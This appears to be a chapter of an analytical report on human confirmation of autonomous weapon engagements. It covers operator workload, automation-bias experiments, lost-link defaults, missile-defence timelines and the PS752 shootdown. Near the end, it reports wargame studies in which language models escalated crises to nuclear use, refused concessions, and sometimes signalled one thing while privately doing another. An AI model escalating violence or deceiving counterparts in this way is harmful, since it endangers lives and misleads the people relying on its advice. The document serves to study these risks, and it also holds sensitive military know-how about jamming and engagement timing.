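### How many cases a crew can handle

If a system refers 60 cases an hour and each takes an operator 90 seconds, the crew has 90 minutes of work every hour. That work requires at least 1.5 operators, even if the cases arrive at regular intervals and nobody rests.

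Because real cases arrive unevenly, they can queue even though two operators would each be busy only 75% of the time on average. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait before anyone opens a case at nearly two minutes. A third operator would cut the wait to about 14 seconds. If all 60 cases arrived within five minutes during a raid, two operators would need 45 minutes to clear them.

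Researchers on uncrewed vehicles have a related formula for how many vehicles one person can control, which they call fan-out. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) gives it as:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it at each turn. If a loitering munition can circle for 270 seconds while it waits and each review takes 90 seconds, one operator can handle four munitions, reviewing one while the other three circle. If a more careful review takes 135 seconds, the operator can handle only three. The formula behind these figures assumes identical vehicles, and this simple version does not allow for several of them needing attention at once.

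The thresholds discussed earlier largely determine this workload. A novelty check that wrongly flags 5% of familiar tracks would produce all 60 referrals from 1,200 tracks an hour, before anything unfamiliar had appeared. A system that referred 34.5% of its cases, as the biomedical classifier did, would need more than eight operators for every 1,000 tracks an hour. A smaller crew means accepting more wrong engagements or more missed threats. Better sensors can reduce referrals without this trade-off, but only if they resolve the doubt that causes them.

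Operators who receive too many referrals may also begin to dismiss them, including the few that matter, if most turn out to be harmless. They may stop checking the system's recommendations when nearly all of them prove correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Operators can also receive too few referrals to stay alert. Boulanin and colleagues point out that people are poor at supervising automation because their attention drifts, and that someone who has not been involved may be unable to catch up in an emergency. A Patriot commander in 2003 described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The 90 seconds allowed for a referral therefore have to include the time an operator needs to work out what is happening. A display that replays the track's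 recent movements could shorten that time, but it can't replace rest, and Ramos was 20 hours into a firefight when he made his mistake.

### What experiments have found

Early experiments compared confirmation (management by consent) with a veto (management by exception). Ruff and colleagues (2002) tested how many simulated remotely operated vehicles one person could control while looking for targets. Confirmation led to clearly better performance than either manual control or a veto. In later simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one operator managed four highly autonomous aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets in a limited time. The veto performed best on several measures, but operators who used it also showed signs of automation bias. Which arrangement works better depends on the task and on whether the experiment rewards speed or accuracy.

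The engineer Mary Cummings and a colleague found a similar risk while working on controls for Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile. They mapped the steps operators take to reach a decision and used the map to work out which steps software should handle. A test of a simple decision aid then revealed the potential for automation bias. A person who must confirm a decision can have the final say and still rely too heavily on the software that prepared it.

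These studies predate today's AI and tested much simpler systems. Two later experiments used the same aircraft-identification task, first with members of the public and then with future army officers.

#### Nine thousand civilians

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, which could be wrong, that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could keep or change their answer. In control rounds, they received no advice.

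People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge helps them judge when to rely on it.

These percentages include both helpful and harmful changes, so they measure reliance on advice, not mistakes. In a separate analysis, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

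People also relied more on advice in the harder rounds, possibly because people under time pressure lean on automation to cope with the extra work. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues applied this hypothesis to missile-strike planning in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came after the easier ones.

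#### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

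Cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. Only about half of the advice was wrong, so the rates were about twice as high in rounds where the AI made a mistake. For those rounds, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

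The cause of the gap is less clear. Cadets receive military training and lessons on working with AI, but the researchers did not assign this training at random. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

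Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The result shows that cadets respond to what they are told about testing, so a misleading claim about a weapon's reliability might influence them more than it would influence civilians.

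The cadets changed their answers about as often when the advice came from a human analyst (6.1%) as when it came from an AI (6.5%). Placing an analyst between the machine and the person who confirms may therefore add little independent checking if the analyst only passes on the machine's conclusion.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They conclude that training that reduces automation bias does not necessarily reduce under-trust. However, these figures may include rounds in which participants kept an answer because the AI had already agreed with it. The paper describes counting only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals almost match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

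Neither experiment is much like a real referral. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them more independent than an operator who sees the machine's label first. They handled ten cases rather than hundreds, and no one would die if they were wrong. The experiments also could not test whether people overlook a threat when the machine gives no warning. The cadets resemble future commanders more closely than the public does, but they are not experienced air-defence operators.

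### Whether confirmation becomes a formality

Critics of confirmation argue that an armed force under pressure will keep the approval step but remove the time needed to make it useful. The arithmetic supports them. If one operator has to clear the 60 referrals an hour that need 1.5 operators, the time for each falls from 90 seconds to 60, with no breaks. One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations, a rate at which one person could approve 180 an hour.

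Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven Smart System, needed 20 people to match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Maven helps people choose targets and is not itself an autonomous weapon. US forces reportedly used it extensively in the 2026 war with Iran to give commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. Commanders could use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets, and the staffing figures do not show which they did.

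The experimental evidence is more encouraging. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice, but they had a picture they could check. Training cannot supply information missing from the screen, and a well-trained operator may still misread a poor display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends keeping designs consistent, especially when upgrading a system people already know.

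Human confirmation is therefore easiest to justify when the operator has a separate source of evidence and enough time to use it. For example, a planner with ten minutes and a live video feed can find a mistake that the targeting software missed. If the operator has five seconds and sees only the software's own symbol, they will usually have to accept the recommendation or reject it on instinct. A narrower target profile or an absolute hold rule may then protect civilians better than requiring confirmation.

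Armed forces could measure the difference by planting wrong nominations in exercises and counting how many the operators catch. A realistic exercise would take time, because if one nomination in 20 is wrong, operators have to review 600 to encounter 30 errors, which takes 15 hours at 90 seconds each. Planting more errors would save time, but operators who expect half the nominations to be wrong may check far more carefully than they would in a war.

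## When confirmation does not arrive: deadlines, lost links and self-defence

An operator may answer a request for confirmation too late, or an enemy may jam the radio link so that the request never arrives. The weapon then follows its default, which the designer had to choose without knowing whether the weapon's assessment of the target would be correct.

| Default | If the machine was right about the target | If it was wrong |
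|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The attacker may get through | An innocent aircraft passes safely |
| Loiter and ask again | The target may escape, or the munition may run out of fuel | The operator gets another chance to find the mistake |
| Return to base | The mission fails, and the weapon has to fly home past enemy and friendly defences | Nobody is hit, and the crew can reuse the weapon |
| Abort and self-destruct | The weapon and the opportunity are both gone | The target survives, though debris may hurt someone |
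| Proceed against a target approved earlier | The attack succeeds if nothing has changed | The wrong engagement goes ahead, and nobody can stop it |

A weapon that needs confirmation for each shot should hold fire if nobody answers, but prior authorisation leaves more options. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) suggests that munitions searching an assigned area for targets could self-destruct or return to base if they find none within the limits planners set. For some missions deep in enemy territory, he would let them keep attacking within those limits after communications fail.

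A veto is the most dangerous arrangement when a link breaks, because the weapon fires unless it receives a stop command, even if the operator is trying to send one. One remedy is a "heartbeat", a signal the operator's station sends every second or so. If several heartbeats fail to arrive, the weapon holds fire, because a stop command might not reach it either.

Loitering is worthwhile only if the link is likely to recover. Under the illustrative penalties used earlier, a target scored 0.90 has an expected loss of 10 if the weapon fires and 18 if it holds, while asking a person adds a loss of 2. If there is a 60% chance of reaching the operator before the target escapes, loitering has an expected loss of 8.4 (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 18). At a 30% chance, it is 13.2. The break-even point is 50%, so these figures favour firing during a long period of jamming, unless the designer has set a separate default.

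An earlier approval also becomes less reliable over time. Suppose an operator is 99% sure of a target, and there is a 1% chance each minute that the target will move away and something else will take its place. After two minutes, the probability that the weapon is still aiming at the right object is about 0.97, below the 0.98 firing threshold. After 18 minutes, it is below 0.83, the threshold when referral is impossible. The designer can therefore make each approval expire after a set time, which should be shorter for a lorry on a busy road than for a fixed radar.

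An opponent who learns what drones do by default when they lose contact can exploit it. If they return home, a jammer protects everything within its range. If they continue the attack, jamming protects fewer targets, but it cuts off the operator who might have noticed a decoy or a passing bus.

### When there is no time to ask

A missile detected at 25 kilometres arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, and in 25 seconds at 1,000 metres per second. That range is realistic for a ship relying on its own radar, because the curve of the Earth hides a missile flying 5 metres above the sea from a radar 20 metres up until the missile is about 28 kilometres away.

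The crew has only part of this time. Suppose, for illustration, that the ship must hit the missile at least 3 kilometres away, its interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, tracking and identification take 10 seconds, and the launcher needs 2 seconds.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it is 3 km from the ship | 73 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Interceptor's flight to that point | −3 | −3 |
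| Tracking and identification | −10 | −10 |
| Launch delay | −2 | −2 |
| Time left for a person to decide | 58 seconds | 7 seconds |

An operator who needs 15 seconds to look at the evidence and answer can confirm a shot at the slower missile but not at the faster one. Above about 730 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of sound, the operator does not have enough time to confirm. The 90-second reviews in the earlier workload example would be too slow for either missile.

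The number of missiles matters as much as their speed. If several of the slower missiles appear together, one operator has time to confirm shots at three of them, and two operators have time for six. If there are more, someone has to approve shots at the whole group at once or let the system fire automatically.

Detecting the missile earlier is the most direct way to gain time. At 1,000 metres per second, each extra kilometre of warning gives the crew one more second, so the operator could confirm a shot if an aircraft or another ship reported the missile at 33 kilometres. That extra warning depends on a data link, which may fail in the same attack.

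The calculation also shows why crews cannot always check one shot before firing the next. If the system fires at the faster missile as soon as it has a track, the interceptor meets it 18.5 seconds after detection, but the crew must order any second launch within 17 seconds of detection. The ship must therefore fire two interceptors together or rely on another weapon. Against the slower missile, the crew could spend 5 seconds assessing the first shot and still have about 35 seconds to decide on a second.

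The machine can still check its own hold rules when human confirmation does not arrive. Software can compare a track with a list of protected corridors in a fraction of a second. A short deadline is therefore a reason to give up confirmation of each shot, but not to switch off a hold.

### Authorising automatic fire in advance

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot all let a crew make most of the decision before a missile appears. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence. In automatic mode it searches, tracks, fires and checks the result by itself, but the crew has a hold-fire control. If Phalanx can hit a missile only in the last 1.5 kilometres, the crew has 5 seconds at the slower of the two speeds above and 1.5 seconds at the faster, so they must decide in advance when to enable automatic mode.

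Aegis controls a whole ship's weapons and gives the crew more choices. Deveraux describes modes in which people set parameters and conditions, and the machine then has varying authority to engage. The US Navy calls the stored conditions doctrine statements. One might cover any track from a certain direction that is below a certain height and above a certain speed. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a further control in *Army of None* (2018), a key-operated switch that prevents Aegis from launching until someone turns it. The Patriot crew can also select automatic engagement for one kind of threat and keep approval for others.

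A hold rule still operates in these modes if it is part of the software or the firing circuit. A valid friendly IFF reply, a speed limit, a closed sector or the Aegis key can still block a shot. Any check that only the operator would have made, such as remembering that a friendly jet is due back, is lost. Public descriptions of the three systems list few of the stored conditions, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection remains in each mode.

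Stored conditions can also be too broad. In February 1991, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri. The crew had authorised automatic fire against missiles, but in practice this allowed the gun to fire at anything its software classified as a missile.

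The stop command lets people veto an attack, but often only for a short time. In the earlier example, an automatic system's interceptor would fly for about 16 seconds before hitting the slower missile and 6.5 seconds before hitting the faster one. To save a misidentified aircraft, someone would have to notice the error and send a destruct command in that time. Deveraux cites the AI analysts Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, who argue that many such systems act too fast for people to challenge them. He concludes that people make the most important decisions earlier, when they set the parameters, position the weapon and activate it. His conclusion is fair for short-range missile defence but less persuasive for slower attacks, where the crew may have most of a minute.

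A self-defence exception can also allow a system to fire without confirmation, and a misclassified object can trigger it, as the loss of the British Tornado in 2003 showed. A narrower exception could require the tracked object to be closing on the battery and only seconds from impact.

Deveraux's own proposal for a protective drone swarm also relaxes human control during an attack. An operator would normally supervise the swarm on a tablet, but if the unit came under heavy attack, a commander could release the operator from that duty to join the fight. Deveraux acknowledges that the swarm may struggle to distinguish friendly from enemy aircraft, especially under electronic attack. Lifting supervision would therefore remove the human veto when mistakes are most likely, unless the drones were strictly limited in where and what they could attack.

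### What American policy requires when the link fails

The lost-link rule in the 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact. A drone could still finish an attack on a target selected before the link broke, and the rule set no time limit on that selection. The rule did not apply to autonomous weapons.

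The Department of Defense left the rule out of the 2023 edition, but some of its effect remains. A drone that switches to choosing its own targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, and a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes normally needs senior review. Designers could not build this behaviour into a semi-autonomous weapon under the old rule, but they can now propose such a drone as an autonomous weapon, and officials decide whether to approve it.

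The general duty to stop or ask also applies when a drone loses contact, so the drone must end an attack that would take it outside its assigned area. If the attack stays within its time and area limits, the lost link does not by itself require the drone to stop.

The 2023 definitions require that operators of supervised defensive weapons be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon system fails. The department's definition of failure includes degraded communications and jamming. This suggests that a weapon does not count as supervised if jamming can disable its stop command. The requirement matters more than it did in 2012 because the exemption from senior review now includes networked defences located away from the base they protect. Operators may depend entirely on a data link to stop these defences.

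### Drones that finish an attack after jamming

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between small attack drones and their pilots. The signal can also fade near the end of a flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Developers have responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the video screen and software tracks it in the video, so the drone keeps flying towards the target if the link fails.

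Autonomous navigation can make a drone much more likely to reach its target. In a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that it raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and they do not measure how often the drones hit the wrong thing.

Terminal guidance of this kind tracks a target that a person chose. Under the American definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over target selection. A drone that loses the link, searches a road and selects a lorry without an operator is an autonomous weapon, even if it uses the same camera and processor. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets autonomously. The claim comes from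 Russia's opponent and does not establish how often the drone attacks without a person choosing the target.

A drone tracking an approved target can end up selecting a different one during the same attack. If the marked lorry disappears behind a building and two similar lorries emerge, the software has to choose which one to follow. The operator approved an attack on only one vehicle, so if the software guesses, it is selecting a target itself. A suitable hold rule would break off the attack if the software lost the target for more than a moment, or if a second object matched it nearly as well. Drones would miss some threats under this rule, because smoke and trees often hide a target briefly.

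A drone can track its target successfully without detecting people who arrive after the pilot's last look. If it loses its link 1 kilometre from the target and flies at 25 metres per second, it takes 40 seconds to get there. In that time, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 60 metres and reach the lorry. A drone with a rule to hold when civilians could be harmed would also need somewhere safe to go if it detected that person.

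Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre that carries video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. The pilot can therefore confirm or abort an attack until the last moment. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so these drones still need a default action for a lost link, but they should need it less often.

### Flight PS752

Iran's procedures already had a cautious default on 8 January 2020, when one of its air-defence units shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. At about 2 a.m. that day, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases used by American forces, and it expected a counterattack. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had placed an SA-15, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles, near Tehran's international airport. Flight 752 took off a little over four hours after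 the missile attack.

The times below come from Iranian investigators. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) found no reason to question the times, although it disputes much of Iran's explanation.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:55 | Controllers clear the airliner to start its engines, after asking the military |
| 06:12 | The airliner takes off |
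| 06:13:56 | The SA-15 operator detects it and begins to treat it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report the target to a coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires a missile |
| 06:14:56 | The cockpit recorder picks up a sound like a detonation |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner crashes |

The first failure was a misalignment. Iran said soldiers moved the SA-15 100 metres at 04:54, after which its direction display was wrong by 105 degrees. The airliner, coming from the airport to the south-east, would have appeared to approach from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. Canadian experts thought such an error was possible but questioned Iran's explanation, because a short move does not usually require recalibration.

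The unit had earlier chances to notice the error. FlightGlobal notes that four other flights left the same airport after the unit moved and before PS752 took off, and that it is unclear why the operator singled out PS752. Iran says the unit was on standby until 06:07, which the Canadian team found hard to believe at a time of maximum alert. If the radar was on, it would have shown the earlier flights in the wrong place too, and the unit's commanders should have caught the mismatch.

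The operator then took the airliner for a cruise missile. The misalignment does not fully explain this mistake, because it would not have changed the target's apparent speed or vertical movement, and PS752 was climbing. The Canadian team did not know how precisely this SA-15 displayed altitude or whether it had an IFF interrogator. Some Russian-made interrogators use a different radio band from civilian transponders, so they might get no reply from an airliner even when both devices are working.

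According to Iran's *Factual Report- PS752 Accident investigation* (2020), another part of the military, the Air Defense Coordination Center, had cleared the flight before departure. Neither Iran nor Canada has shown whether word of the clearance reached the SA-15 crew. Iran says the operator's message never got through, and the centre's recordings contain no trace of it. Global Affairs Canada could not confirm that the operator tried to call. It found no evidence of jamming and thought an overloaded network or command post was a plausible cause. Overload is a particular problem for a confirmation rule because it is most likely when many units need answers at once.

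The written default in this situation was to hold fire. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* quotes the Iranian investigators' statement that operators who cannot reach the centre and receive no command "are not authorised to fire". The operator fired 20 seconds after the attempted call. A Revolutionary Guard general said the operator had only 10 seconds to decide, but Iran's own timeline shows 43 seconds between detection and launch. Another 30 seconds passed before the second missile, which gave the operator another chance to wait for an answer.

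Most of this account depends on information from Iran, whose civilian investigators treated the military's actions as outside their scope. The Canadian team had classified intelligence but no access to the witnesses or the unit's recorders. It found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval, and thought it very unlikely that he had authority to do so. It rejected the idea that he was the sole cause, and put heavy blame on the officials who kept Tehran's airspace open and the commanders who failed to supervise the unit.

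If the account is right, the case shows that a confirmation rule is not enough without a mechanism to enforce it. Iran had a rule and a safe default, but the launcher could fire without a message from the centre. The case also shows that operators can disobey such a rule under the conditions it was written for. It cannot show how often other operators obeyed the same rule, and most refusals to fire leave no public record.

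An interlock would have enforced the rule by keeping the missiles locked until the centre sent a valid code, so they would have stayed locked when the call failed. The interlock would not have corrected the misalignment, though. If the call had gone through, an officer who relied on the operator's description might have approved the shot. To catch the error, the centre would have had to compare the reported target with its own radar picture and the list of cleared flights.

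An interlock could leave the battery unable to defend itself in a real attack, because an enemy would only have to cut its communications. SA-15 crews already expect to be among the first targets. Requiring a second crew member's consent instead would keep the battery usable, but both people would be looking at the same misaligned display. Closing the airspace would have protected the airliner whatever the battery's default was, and would have made a looser default easier to justify.

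According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021), Iran says it has acted to prevent a repeat but has not described the changes, so it is unknown whether its launchers now have an interlock. Even an interlock would have allowed the same shot if it released automatically after 20 seconds without an answer.

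## Confirmation before force is stepped up or a conflict widens

Escalation has two meanings for an autonomous weapon. In a single encounter, it means moving from a warning to lethal force, as when a guard robot at a checkpoint signals to an approaching car and then fires at it. In a conflict between states, it means an act that intensifies the fighting or spreads it to new places, targets or countries. Commanders may want human confirmation in both cases. The person confirming a shot at the checkpoint mainly has to judge whether the driver understood the warning, while the person confirming a strike that might widen a war mainly has to judge how another government will react.

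### From warning to lethal force

Armed forces use the term "escalation of force" for stepping up force in stages during a single encounter. Soldiers at a checkpoint might use lights and signs, then warning shots, then shots at the engine, and only then shots at the driver. Each earlier step gives an innocent driver another chance to stop and gives the soldiers more evidence of what the driver intends.

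Before each increase in force against an approaching car, a machine could hold until the driver has had time to respond. Suppose the car approaches at 15 metres per second, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 5.5 seconds and 60 metres to stop. If the machine first signals at 150 metres, a cooperative driver will stop about 90 metres away. If it first signals at 50 metres, even a cooperative driver could not stop in time, so the car's continued approach is almost no evidence of the driver's intent.

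A timer running out does not show that anyone understood the warning. The crew of USS Vincennes repeatedly warned Iran Air Flight 655 by radio before firing. The airliner could not receive the calls made on a military frequency, and its crew may not have realised that the calls on the civilian emergency channel were meant for them. An operator who receives a referral should therefore see which warnings the machine gave and whether the other side could have seen or heard them.

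A commander can also set a longer hold when a robot is at the checkpoint without soldiers, because holding fire on a possible car bomb then mainly risks the robot rather than a crew's lives.

### Lawful targets that need higher approval

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a Russian radar station at Armavir that detects ballistic missiles. The target was military, and there was no obvious doubt about its identity or risk to civilians. American officials were still concerned, because Russia uses such radars to detect a nuclear attack and might misread the loss of one as preparation for such an attack. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia was using the radars to monitor Ukrainian military activity, a disagreement that a drone's sensors could not have settled.

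A target's location and nationality can matter as much as its function in determining whether a strike widens a conflict. On 24 November 2015 a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber that, according to Turkey, had spent 17 seconds in its airspace. Russia denied that the jet had crossed the border and imposed economic sanctions. Turkish leaders said they had not known the jet was Russian, and President Erdoğan suggested they might have acted differently if they had. Identifying the aircraft as a military intruder was enough under Turkey's border rules, but judging the likely consequences of shooting it down also required knowing its nationality.

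Rules of engagement reserve some decisions for senior commanders or political leaders. A local commander may have authority to attack tanks in an assigned area, but not to fire across a border or at the forces of a country that has not joined the war. American rules let commanders withhold such authority from their subordinates, although units keep the right of self-defence.

The 2013 edition of *Joint Targeting*, an American doctrine, separates no-strike entities, which forces must not attack, from restricted targets, which are valid targets that a commander has placed under specific limits. A restriction might forbid damage to a bridge that friendly troops need later. The doctrine also describes sensitive targets, which can require national-level review. A target can qualify as sensitive because of expected civilian harm or because a strike could have serious political consequences.

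### Turning reserved decisions into hold rules

A machine can detect some of the conditions under which a commander wants to be asked for confirmation, though it cannot predict how a foreign government will react. The rules below are examples.

| Hold rule | What the machine checks | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Protected area | Whether the weapon, target or flight path would enter it | Borders, buffer distances and any exceptions |
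| Restricted target class | Whether the target may be an early-warning radar, a nuclear launcher or a third country's ship | An up-to-date list and the approval level for each class |
| Limit on repeated fire | How many engagements have taken place in a given period | The number allowed before someone must review the situation |
| Hold after an unexpected exchange | Whether shots, losses or new participants fall outside the plan | A description of the plan and the authority to resume |

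The protected area needs a buffer for navigation errors. If jamming makes a drone's position error grow by 1 metre per second, the error reaches 600 metres after ten minutes. A fixed 500-metre buffer would then be too small, so the buffer should grow for as long as the drone lacks a reliable position.

Limits on repeated fire have to cover the whole group. If 100 drones may each attack once, the group can make 100 attacks without any drone exceeding its own limit. A commander who wants no more than 12 attacks could allot two attacks to each of six drones. The drones could transfer unused attacks to one another while connected, but a drone that lost contact could use only those it already held.

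The system should hold an attack whenever the probability that the target belongs to a restricted class exceeds a low threshold, such as 1%, and refer the decision to whoever has authority over that class. For example, software may assign a 90% probability to an ordinary air-defence radar and 10% to a restricted early-warning radar. A rule that checks only the most likely label would let the attack proceed.

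The hold after an unexpected exchange is meant to keep two automatic systems from triggering each other repeatedly. Suppose each side fires two shots for every one it receives. One accidental shot leads to two in reply, then four, then eight. If each reply takes 5 seconds, the tenth comes within 50 seconds and contains 1,024 shots. If the side that fired by accident holds after the first reply, and the other side fires only in response, the exchange ends after three shots, though the side that holds has to absorb two of them.

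In *Army of None*, Scharre discusses a partial precedent from financial markets. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a futures exchange paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The exchange could stop every trader in that contract at once. In a military crisis, nobody has such power over both sides, so a pause may leave one side exposed while the other keeps firing. A safer pause would stop counterattacks but still let the system intercept incoming missiles.

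### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation. The human players controlled forces that included autonomous systems and changed the systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended.

A player who turns on automatic fire to look committed also gives up the time in which someone might notice a mistake. Unless the opponent can observe the setting, they won't see that commitment until the weapon fires. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. For example, a ship might turn away to show restraint, but software that tracks only the ship's weapons and range may treat it as much of a threat as before.

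The study was exploratory, and a single wargame cannot show how often such escalation would happen or whether human crews would have avoided it. Answering those questions would require comparison groups. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that had such groups. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the organisers randomly varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. That design can measure how people respond to a rival's AI, but not how an autonomous weapon behaves.

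### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) replaced the human players with large language models, which ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. They tested GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, with ten runs for each combination of model and scenario. The three scenarios began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated in some runs, often through arms races, and that version of GPT-4 was the most prone to violent escalation. Nuclear attacks were rare.

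*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they changed considerably with the scenario. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference. The models were therefore a poor substitute for a varied group of human decision-makers.

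In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer nuclear crisis game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power in six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The seven scenarios included alliance disputes, competition for resources, fear of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ.

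| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself, so the last column represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. The levels are cumulative, so a model that threatened a strategic strike counted as having passed the tactical level even if it had not used a tactical weapon.

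Deadlines appeared to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It passed the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended appearances and in every appearance with a deadline. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the story.

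None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Nuclear threats and attacks also did little to make opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath Payne could observe.

The game also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the affected player knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times through an accident, although it had already chosen extreme nuclear actions. Gemini reached it once, deliberately.

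Simple changes to a model's instructions or settings may alter such results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused an earlier wargame design and found that two non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation. This makes it harder to treat aggression as a fixed property of a model, and it means a user could make a model more aggressive by changing its instructions, perhaps without realising it.

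The models in these simulations chose national policies from written menus. They did not interpret radar signals or control a firing circuit, and no fixed hold rule or human commander could stop them. The simulations therefore do not directly measure how weapons behave, and are more relevant to a headquarters that asks a language model for advice before approving a strike. The fictional leaders' personalities and the prospect of defeat may also have encouraged aggressive play. A model that recommends restraint in a test without a deadline may give very different advice when its instructions include one.

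### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched one ballistic missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators later attributed the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very tense.

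Petrov had reasons to doubt the computer. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed an attack. The warning system did not use his expectation about the size of an attack as evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack and a false alarm seemed equally likely at first, and that 1% of real attacks but 50% of false alarms would appear as a handful of missiles. Seeing only five missiles would then lower the chance of a real attack to about 2% (0.01 ÷ 0.51).

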